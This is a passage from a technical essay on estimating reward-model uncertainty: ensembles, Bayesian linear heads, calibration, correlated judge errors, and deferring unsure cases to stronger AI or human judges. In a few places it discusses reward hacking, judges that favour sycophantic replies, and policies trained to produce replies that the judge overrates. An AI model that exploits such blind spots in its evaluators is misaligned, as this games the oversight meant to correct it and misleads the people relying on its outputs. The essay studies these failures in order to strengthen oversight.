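Suppose 1,000 people compare two jokes and each joke gets 500 votes. A good model would predict 50%, and asking another 1,000 people would only confirm it. By contrast, raters have never compared reply D with anything. D should beat reply B 73% of the time if raters care only about accuracy, and 27% if they care only about length. A modeller who finds both possibilities equally plausible also predicts 50%, but a few dozen comparisons between B and D would show which is nearer the truth.

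The uncertainty about D is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data and more feedback can reduce it. The uncertainty about the jokes is aleatoric, meaning it comes from differences between people and from the same person answering differently on different days. More feedback would let us measure this variation more precisely but would not reduce it.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out a standard way to separate the two. For a single comparison it amounts to

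$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

where $\theta$ is a set of weights that fits the feedback and $p_\theta$ is the probability those weights give to the first reply. The total is 0.25 in both examples. For the jokes it is all aleatoric, because every plausible set of weights gives 50%. For D and B, about 0.05 is epistemic and 0.20 aleatoric, since even someone who knew the right weights could not be sure what a single rater would choose. The epistemic part is smaller, but it matters more to a best-of-N program, because it is the part that leaves open which reply is better.

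If only one person judges each pair, a surprising choice could come from an unusual rater or a poor model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore uses four datasets in which several people judged each comparison, and trains a model to predict how much their judgments vary. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model raters to match the spread of human preferences instead of a single verdict. For one 9-billion-parameter model, this reduced the mean squared error to 0.076, still a typical error of about 28 percentage points.

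These methods estimate disagreement among people, but a developer deciding where to collect more feedback needs to know how much uncertainty that feedback could remove. The two quantities are easy to confuse. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measures uncertainty both as the spread of scores among ten reward models and as a language model's estimate of the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text. It puts both measures into the same training formula, although more feedback could narrow the spread among the models but not the range of people's tastes.

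### The spread of an ensemble

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same feedback and see how far their scores differ. Such a group is called an ensemble. Its members usually differ in their random starting weights, and sometimes each also learns from a different random sample of the comparisons. The ensemble's verdict is the average of the members' scores, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

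$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(d_k - \bar d)^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of models, $d_k$ is the lead that model $k$ gives one reply over another, and $\bar d$ is the average lead.

Suppose five models are trained on the feedback on A, B and C, and give accuracy weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, with the rest of the weight on length. All five score C exactly 1 point above B, so the spread is zero. Their leads for D over B are −0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the spread is 0.45. The spread correctly shows that the feedback doesn't settle the comparison between D and B.

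But we can learn little about raters from the size of that spread. Accuracy and length always rise together in A, B and C, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If the developer had started all five models with equal weights, they would have agreed perfectly about D for no good reason. Some methods therefore penalise each model for moving away from its own random start, which helps to keep the models different.

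Large reward models usually start from the same pretrained language model, which limits how much they can differ. Even so, Banerjee and colleagues found that ten models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. It is hard to tell how much of that variation is real disagreement, because scores can also differ without changing how any two answers compare.

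### Scores that can shift by a constant

A constant added to every score cancels out of comparisons, and as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, it can even be different for each prompt. This is harmless in a single reward model that chooses between replies to one prompt. In an ensemble it can produce nonsense:

| | Score of B | Score of D | Lead of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
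| Model 3 | −8 | −7 | 1 |

All three models score D 1 point higher, but the standard deviation of D's scores is 10. A cautious developer who gave each reply its lowest score in the ensemble would always be using Model 3's score. The standard deviation can also understate disagreement. If one model gives B a 2 and D a 3, and another gives B a 4 and D a 3, D's scores have no spread, but the models rank the two replies in opposite orders.

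Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the training objective,

$$\eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$$

which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero, so that all the models settle on roughly the same constant. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked. The penalty applies only to pairs in the training data, however, so the models could still drift apart on unfamiliar prompts. It is safer to measure the spread of the leads, as in the formula above, or of the probabilities, because the constant cancels out of both. Reward models trained on marks for individual replies don't have this problem, since the marks fix the constant.

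### A Bayesian linear head

An ensemble tries only a handful of possible weights, but a formula can account for all possible weights at once because the last step of a standard reward model is linear. The formula treats the language model as fixed and only the weights in that last step as uncertain. Before any feedback, the modeller assumes that each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and precision $\lambda$, which is one divided by the variance.

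Each comparison then narrows the range of plausible weights, but only in the direction in which the two replies differ. A matrix $H$ keeps a record of these directions:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum (z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{rejected}})(z_{\text{chosen}} - z_{\text{rejected}})^{\top}$$

where $z_{\text{chosen}}$ and $z_{\text{rejected}}$ are the lists of numbers that represent the two replies in a comparison. For a new comparison between replies that differ by $z$, the standard deviation of the lead is

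$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

Take $\lambda = 1$, and suppose raters have compared each pair among A, B and C once. B differs from A by 1 in accuracy and 1 in length, as C does from B, and C differs from A by 2 in both. So

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7&6\\6&7\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{13}\begin{pmatrix}7&-6\\-6&7\end{pmatrix}$$

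For C against B, $z$ is (1, 1) and $u$ is $\sqrt{2/13}$, or about 0.39. For D against B, $z$ is (1, −1) and $u$ is $\sqrt{26/13}$, or about 1.41. The same calculation with other amounts of feedback gives:

| Comparison | No feedback | Three comparisons among A, B and C | 100 rounds of those three | One round, plus D against B once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | 1.41 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
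| D against B | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| E against B | 8.06 | 6.51 | 6.37 | 3.92 |

Three hundred comparisons among A, B and C leave the uncertainty about D unchanged, because none of them involves a trade-off between accuracy and length. A single comparison that does involve one cuts that uncertainty by two fifths. It also reduces the uncertainty about E, the reply with accuracy 10 and length 1, which nobody has rated.

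The 1.41 for D comes entirely from the modeller's choice of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 4$ the figure would be 0.71, and the feedback on A, B and C could not show which $\lambda$ is better. Developers usually choose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out comparisons, but these come from the same source as the training data and so have the same weakness. The formula is therefore more reliable for identifying which comparisons the feedback does not settle than for estimating how large the error might be.

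A common shortcut also affects the numbers. The full formula multiplies each comparison's contribution by $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving these factors out, because they change whenever the weights do and the program would have to recompute the whole sum. If C leads B by 1, B leads A by 1 and C leads A by 2, including the factors raises $u$ for C against B from 0.39 to 0.87 but doesn't change D's figure.

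The measured uncertainty also depends on whether $z$ describes one reply or the difference between two. *RewardUQ* calculates $u$ for each reply and adds the two values to find the largest and smallest plausible lead. In the example, $u$ is 0.78 for B, 1.18 for C and 1.62 for D. The sums are 1.96 for C against B and 2.40 for D against B, so the familiar comparison looks almost as uncertain as the new one. The sum overstates the uncertainty for C against B because much of the uncertainty about their scores comes from the same weights and cancels when we subtract one score from the other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the formula to the difference between a reply and an average.

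### Calibration

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, replies given a 70% chance of winning a comparison should win about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A tester groups predictions of similar probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If 600 predictions average 60% and come true 55% of the time, and another 400 average 90% and come true 80% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

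A model can be well calibrated overall and still make errors that are hard to find. Suppose it predicts 70% for 200 comparisons, but the true chance is 90% in half of them and 50% in the other half. The true chances average 70%, so the model is perfectly calibrated over the group even though every prediction is off by 20 points.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found something similar in ensembles that judged summaries of Reddit posts. The combined predictions were well calibrated. To test whether an ensemble's spread was related to its errors, they needed the true probability for each comparison, so they trained one model on all the human feedback and used it as an artificial rater. They then trained ensembles on some of that rater's choices. The correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error was at most 0.36.

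Gleave and Irving also used the models to choose which 4,096 comparisons people should label. They tried three methods, two of which used the ensemble's members, and none produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random. One method picked the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, and they suspect that it mostly found pairs on which people disagree. They attribute the ensemble's weak signal to its members all starting from the same pretrained language model.

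### Comparing the methods

Researchers have since proposed many uncertainty methods, but usually tested only the one they were using. *RewardUQ* compares four of them under the same conditions. One is the Bayesian linear head. Two are ensembles, one made of 20 small networks that share a fixed language model and the other of 8 sets of adjustments to the language model itself. The fourth uses the probability-based reward model design. It repeats the calculation 20 times with different parts of the model's internal representation switched off at random, and takes the spread of the results as its measure of uncertainty.

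The researchers trained these on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that another team had trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They tested the resulting models on the original RewardBench.

Each method gives every reply a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two replies do not overlap. The measure used to rank the methods rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones:

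$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are how many of each were confident. If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and is confident in 2 of its 20 errors, it scores 0.42. If it is confident in 10 of its errors instead of 2, the score drops to 0.20.

The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the 62,000-comparison dataset. Results depended most on the language model's size and starting point. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, and worse than the other two when it had not. This makes sense because the uncertainty formula can only use distinctions that the fixed model already represents. The gains from larger models shrank as size increased,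 which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

The expected calibration error was usually below 10 percentage points. The actual frequencies seldom fell far outside the ranges, but this is a weak test because a range of 0% to 100% would always pass. One ensemble became clearly worse on this test at 32 billion parameters.

The researchers deliberately measured only the quality of the estimates. They did not train any language model against the scores, so the results do not show whether better estimates lead to better replies.

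### Confident and wrong

All these estimates depend on what the model can represent. Suppose reply F has the same accuracy and length as C but insults the reader. If accuracy and length are the only attributes on the list, C and F differ by (0, 0), so the Bayesian formula gives $u = 0$, which means complete certainty that C and F are equally good. More feedback or a different $\lambda$ will not change that. A modern language model surely represents an insult differently from a polite answer, but it might represent two medical replies that differ only in a decimal point almost identically, and then $u$ would be close to zero too.

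If the feedback includes pairs like C and F, raters will consistently choose the polite reply. The model can't distinguish the two replies, so it treats the choices as random disagreement among people. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this confusion in a simple experiment. They trained an ensemble of ten networks to predict points along a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side. The networks smoothed out the oscillations, so their predictions there were wrong in similar ways, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The ensemble attributed the errors to noise in the data, although that side had almost none.

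An ensemble trained on one dataset also misses some of the uncertainty that comes from having that dataset rather than another. When Jiménez and colleagues trained ten networks on each of 20 fresh datasets, the predictions varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking separately for systematic error.

Feedback sometimes contains evidence of a missing attribute. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot estimates how well its known attributes can explain what a person shows it. If no weighting explains the behaviour well, the robot tries to learn a new attribute instead of adjusting its weights. This method can work only after the attribute has affected someone's choices, so it gives no warning about the first reply that has the attribute.

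Errors that all the members of an ensemble share are just as hard to detect. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ models share and a part $e$ of its own. If the parts are independent, then

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

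Disagreement among the models does not reflect the error they share. With five models, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.25, the scores typically differ from their average by about 0.45, but the average is typically off by about 1.02. With 500 models, it would still be off by about 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result about training. As an ensemble grows, a language model trained on the ensemble's average score approaches the model that the correct reward would produce, but only if the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, it approaches the model that the biased reward would produce.

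Recent measurements suggest that language models used as judges share many of their errors. If the average correlation between the errors of $J$ judges is $\rho$, their verdicts contain as much evidence as

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges of preference data were worth about 3.5, even when they agreed unanimously. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

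An ensemble of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested could confidently but wrongly favor a flattering reply, since all five were biased toward flattery. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models used as judges preferred sycophantic replies about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles tend to estimate their uncertainty well for replies near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for replies far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In one of their examples, all the members gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Signals that do not rely on disagreement between members, such as distance from the training data or the prediction error of a separate network, might still flag such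 a reply as unusual.

No calculation on the scores alone can rule out a shared error. If five models all give a reply a 4, the reply may be worth 4, or it may be worth 1 and all five overrate it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, and Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem remains for any number of models. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as careful human ratings or a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

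Outside evidence also has errors. If a developer compares five models with one noisy judge, the judge's noise looks exactly like an error that all five models share. Two judges with independent errors would solve this, but such judges are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank replies in opposite orders. On the mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers, the researchers tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error. With 80 pairs of replies, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

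## Abstaining and asking a better judge

Outside evidence takes time or money to get, so a developer has to choose which verdicts to check. One way is to accept the reward model's verdict on a comparison when its confidence is fairly high. Otherwise, the model abstains and the comparison goes to a better judge, such as a careful person or a larger AI model that reasons before it answers.

### When to ask

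Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1 and asking the judge costs $c$. If the model gives its own verdict, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong. If it asks, the expected cost is $c$ plus the judge's chance of being wrong. It should therefore ask when

$$P(\text{model wrong}) > c + P(\text{judge wrong})$$

With a penalty of $c = 0.12$ for asking and a judge who is wrong 8% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 0.20, so the model should ask whenever its confidence is below 80%.

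Suppose the model is 95% confident in 700 comparisons and 65% confident in another 300, and that these probabilities are accurate. Suppose also that the judge is wrong 8% of the time, and that each error adds 1 to the total loss and each question adds 0.12. If the model never asks, the loss is 35 + 105 = 140. If it always asks, the loss is 120 for the questions plus 80 for the judge's errors, or 200. If it asks only about the 300 less certain comparisons, the loss is 35 for the model's errors, 36 for the questions and 24 for the judge's errors, or 95.

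If each error did ten times as much harm and the price of a question stayed the same, $c$ would fall to 0.012, and the model should query the judge when its confidence is below about 91%. Above 92%, it should not query the judge even if questions were free, because the judge would be more likely to be wrong than the model.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a simpler version of this rule, published by Chow in 1970, in which abstaining has a fixed penalty. If that penalty is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the model's confidence is above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same choice. This helps with new options, for which exact probabilities are hard to get.

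But the judge's 8% is an average, which can mislead. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best rule compares the model's and the judge's chances of being right on each case. A single confidence threshold is enough if the judge is equally reliable on every case. It can fail if the judge is a specialist who knows less than the model about some subjects, or if some cases have no predictable answer. For example, if two jokes are equally popular, the model gives each a 50% chance of winning, which is far below the threshold. But even a perfect judge could not predict a single rater's choice any better, so asking would waste 0.12.

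### Referring only unfamiliar pairs

The model should therefore ask a better judge when it lacks data, not only when two replies are close. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model takes a prompt and two replies together and outputs the difference in score between the first reply and the second. They chose this design because adding a constant to both scores would not change the difference. They trained the model on 6,766 human comparisons, showing it each pair in both orders.

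To measure uncertainty they used a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. It limits how much some of the network's layers can stretch the differences between inputs, then converts the internal representation $h$ of each pair into a long list of random cosines, $\phi(h)$. The uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,\phi(h)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor and the program calculates the matrix $\Sigma$ from the training pairs, much as for a Bayesian linear head. The cosines make $u$ depend on distance. If we multiply the lists for two pairs term by term and add up the results, we get approximately a constant times $e^{-d^2/2}$, the same kernel that served earlier for judging options by resemblance. As in other Gaussian processes, the uncertainty therefore rises with distance from the training data.

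The model divides its raw lead by $u$. A raw lead of 2 means an 88% chance of winning when $u$ is 1, but only 81% when $u$ is 1.4. If $u$ is above a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1 instead of using the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger language model that writes out its reasoning before it picks a reply or declares a tie. Two equally good jokes of a familiar kind would have a low $u$, so the system would not send them to DeepSeek-R1.

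Xu and colleagues tested this on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, whose pairs are designed so that a reply's style can mislead the model. For comparison, they also referred the same number of pairs at random:

| Threshold for $u$ | RM-Bench: referred | Accuracy | Accuracy, random referral | RewardBench: referred | Accuracy | Accuracy, random referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0% | 68.0% | – | 0% | 87.3% | – |
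| 1.45 | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| 1.40 | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 1.35 | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 1.30 | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Judge alone | 100% | 88.1% | – | 100% | 92.3% | – |

This measure of uncertainty beat random choice at every threshold, unlike the ensemble methods that Gleave and Irving tested. On ordinary chat in RewardBench, the combined system at the lowest threshold was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1 alone, so the two models must have made different errors.

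The table also shows how far to lower the threshold on each benchmark. On RM-Bench, lowering it from 1.35 to 1.30 refers another 17.4% of the pairs and raises accuracy by 5.3 points, so each extra question prevents 0.30 errors on average. That is worthwhile if asking a question is considered as bad as making 0.12 errors. Referring all the remaining pairs would prevent only 0.11 errors per question, which is slightly too few. On RewardBench, even lowering the threshold from 1.40 to 1.35 prevents only 0.09 errors per question. The best of these thresholds would therefore be 1.30 for RM-Bench and 1.40 for RewardBench, and a developer cannot know in advance which would suit a kind of reply that nobody has seen.

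The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the model's win rate was 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Referring 18.3% of pairs raised it to 29.8%, while referring about as many at random gave 28.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 25.4% without referral, 26.5% with it and 26.0% with random referral. On MT-Bench, the best score with referral was 7.71 out of 10, up from 7.65, but one of the random versions scored the same. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and AI models graded all three tests.

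### Judges that abstain with a guarantee

A developer cannot tell from a threshold of 1.30 how many errors to expect. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) choose the threshold to meet a target set by the user, such as that an AI judge should agree with the majority of people on at least 90% of the comparisons it decides. The method needs a calibration set of a few hundred comparisons with known human verdicts. A program starts with a very strict confidence threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step, it counts the judge's errors among the comparisons above the threshold and calculates the highest true error rate that is plausible given that count. It stops before that rate exceeds 10%.

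Suppose the judge decides 200 of the calibration comparisons and gets 12 wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and the highest plausible rate, with 90% confidence, is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 16 wrong, the observed rate would be 8%, but the highest plausible rate would be about 11%, so the threshold would fail.

How often the judge has to abstain depends on how well its confidence predicts its errors. Jung and colleagues found that language models were overconfident, so they had each model imitate several annotators, using a few examples of annotated comparisons for each one, and treated disagreement among the imitated annotators as low confidence. They also ordered the judges from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral-7B went first, GPT-3.5 judged the comparisons on which Mistral-7B had low confidence, and GPT-4 judged those that remained. If GPT-4's confidence was also low,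 the system abstained.

On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4's judgments matched people's about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. With a target of 85% agreement, the three judges together decided 63.2% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 made fewer than a fifth of the decisions. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 85% almost never met the target.

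*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a measure of confidence that takes less compute. It shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the results. If the judge gives a reply a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, so most of the apparent confidence disappears.

Their guarantee is about the average error rate. With a target of 10%, each right verdict in the calibration set earns 0.1 points and each wrong one loses 0.9, and a threshold passes if the total is at least 1. A judge that decides 100 comparisons can therefore make 9 errors, since 91 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.9 = 1. In tests the error rate was always just under 10%, but the share of comparisons decided varied greatly:

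| Judge | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 43% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 58% | 94% |

Better judges abstain less, so current models would probably decide more than these older ones.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the idea by having an unsure judge search the web first and abstain only if it remains unsure. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends it to more than two replies, as best-of-N requires. Its method makes a shortlist that very probably contains the reply people prefer, then picks one reply from the list or abstains.

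All these guarantees assume that new comparisons come from the same source as the calibration set, and a new option often breaks that assumption. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of the ordinary comparisons it decides, but confidently wrong on 60% of comparisons of some new kind. If the new kind grows to a fifth of the comparisons it decides, its overall error rate doubles to 20%, even though the threshold stays the same and the judge abstains no more often. Training a language model against the judge could make such comparisons more common, because the training favours whatever the judge overrates.

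Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by calibrating on replies from some language models and judging replies from others. The target still held in more than 90% of runs, with slightly more abstentions. But the prompts came from the same website, so this is weak evidence about very unusual replies. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends watching for drift in the data and recalibrating when it becomes large. Recalibrating requires new human verdicts, and the errors that reveal the drift will already have happened.

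### Asking when a mistake is permanent

The rule at the start of this section treats each error as a fixed penalty that a system can make up for later, but some errors can't be made up for. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards. They imagine an agent with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell from experience which is which, and it can only try once. No learning method can guarantee a good result here unless the agent has another source of information, such as a mentor.

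*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent with a mentor. The agent assigns a probability to each of a list of possible world models. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability, and values each plan by the lowest expected reward the plan has under any of them.

For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 under all of them, while a new plan is worth 0.9 under the first two and 0 under the third. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the new plan. If $\beta$ is 0.95, it also considers the third and chooses the familiar plan.

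An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then estimates how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

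Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that a program of limited complexity could recognise, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

Here $w$ is the initial probability of a pessimistic model that matches the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can count against this model, so the agent keeps considering it if $\beta$ is high enough. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, even if the designers never thought of the event.

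If $w$ is one in a million, $\beta$ has to be 0.99999999 for the theorem to guarantee a probability of 99%. The list must also contain the true model of the world, and the calculation is far too large for any real computer. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would probably leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor.

Plaut and colleagues instead rely on resemblance between situations, each described by $n$ numbers. They assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Replacing the mentor's action in the current situation with the one from a situation at distance $d$ changes the chance of avoiding disaster by at most $L \times d$, for some constant $L$. An ordinary learning method proposes an action, and the agent takes it if it has seen the mentor choose the same action in a situation within a small distance $\varepsilon$.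 Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and remembers it. It also asks at random now and then to improve its proposals.

With this method, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the fraction of decisions on which it asks both fall towards zero over time. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), had covered only the avoidance of disaster, whereas the new proof also covers ordinary reward. But the number of questions in $T$ decisions can grow as fast as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constant factors, a million decisions give:

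| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions per million decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

The agent has to ask at least once in each region of possible situations, and the number of regions grows exponentially with $n$. If each of the $n$ numbers has 10 distinguishable levels, there are 10 regions when $n$ is 1 and 10 billion when $n$ is 10. Language models represent a reply with thousands of numbers, so the guarantee would allow a question about almost every reply. Plaut and colleagues expect starting with a set of past decisions to help considerably.

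The proof also requires a perfect measure of distance. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm, the measure must place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, because an agent that treats them as similar will not ask for help.

### How good the judge is on hard cases

Both theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't protect against the mentor's mistakes. They also rely on the mentor acting, which is easier than judging someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter note that we might trust a mentor never to stumble into a complicated disaster, but not to recognise the steps that lead to one. A rater who checks a strange reply has the harder task of judging what someone else produced.

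The judge's error rate on referred cases can also be much higher than its average. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested committees of people on questions from several AI benchmarks. Unaided, the committees were right 62.5% of the time overall, but only 36.7% of the time on questions that one AI model had got wrong. With help from an AI assistant, their accuracy rose on the questions the model had got right but fell to 20.6% on those it had got wrong. A second model and assistant showed the same pattern. The comparison does not prove that the assistance caused the drop, but a developer who wants an independent opinion should not show the judge the model's verdict or reasoning first.

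An AI judge may share even more of the model's errors, because the errors of different language models are strongly correlated. Suppose the judge is wrong on 30% of the referred cases instead of 8%. With $c$ at 0.12, asking is then worthwhile only if the model's chance of error is above 42%. That chance should never exceed 50% in a choice between two replies, so there would be little reason to ask.

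When the model is confidently wrong, it does not abstain, so the judge does not see the error. A partial remedy is to send the judge a small random sample of confident verdicts as well. If 2% of 100,000 confident verdicts involve a new kind of reply that the model misjudges, a sample of 500 will contain about 10 of them, enough for an alert judge to notice a pattern. If the judge makes the same mistake about these replies, the sample will not reveal the problem.

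### Scarce time

In the largest test of referral during training, Xu and colleagues sent 21,363 pairs to DeepSeek-R1. That would take less than two hours at the 200 requests a minute that the service allowed in their benchmark tests. A person spending two minutes on each pair would need about 700 hours, and training often uses far more prompts than the roughly 20,000 in this experiment.

Good AI judges are also expensive. *OSReward* (2026), which tests how well models judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, found that Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the hardest cases and cost about $100 to judge the whole test set once. The cheapest models were right less than half the time on those cases. Reinforcement learning can require millions of verdicts, so asking the best of these judges every time would be too expensive.

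A developer can reserve human raters for the cases that first a reward model and then an AI judge have declined to decide. In the Chatbot Arena test, that would still have left people with more than a third of the comparisons. If questions arrive faster than people can answer them carefully, the developer should raise $c$ until they can keep up. Otherwise the raters will rush and give first impressions instead of the careful verdicts the developer is paying for.

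### When the judge has no settled view

The judge's error rate also makes sense only if each comparison has a right answer. Jung and colleagues had several people rate the same comparisons. On average, 90% of raters sided with the majority when the AI judge gave a verdict, but only 82% did when it abstained. Abstention therefore tends to send people the questions they disagree on more.

Taking a majority vote among raters hides their disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer one reply, an AI judge that always predicts the majority will look perfect, although 40% of raters disagree with it. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), measuring AI judges against majority votes often makes them appear to match or surpass people when raters disagree. Asking more raters would reveal the split, but the developer would still have to decide whose preference to follow.

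Even a single person may not yet have a preference about something wholly new. If only experience can form that preference, as with the commuter's final verdict on the railway, a more careful question beforehand will not reveal it, but a small trial might. The planners could pay some commuters to use a similar line for a month, and a developer could let a few users follow an unusual kind of advice before asking them whether it was good.

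A trial takes time and is no use for irreversible actions. If a best-of-N program abstains on an unfamiliar reply, it has to send the user a familiar one or nothing.

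## Marking down unfamiliar options

Always falling back on a familiar reply is a crude form of caution because it treats a slightly unusual reply like a bizarre one. When nobody is available to judge, a program can instead lower each option's score according to how uncertain that score is, then choose the option with the highest adjusted score. An unfamiliar option can still win, but its original score must be high enough to make up for the larger reduction.

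### A robot that meets lava

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot navigating to a target. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She never thought of lava and set no penalty for it, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into any it meets.

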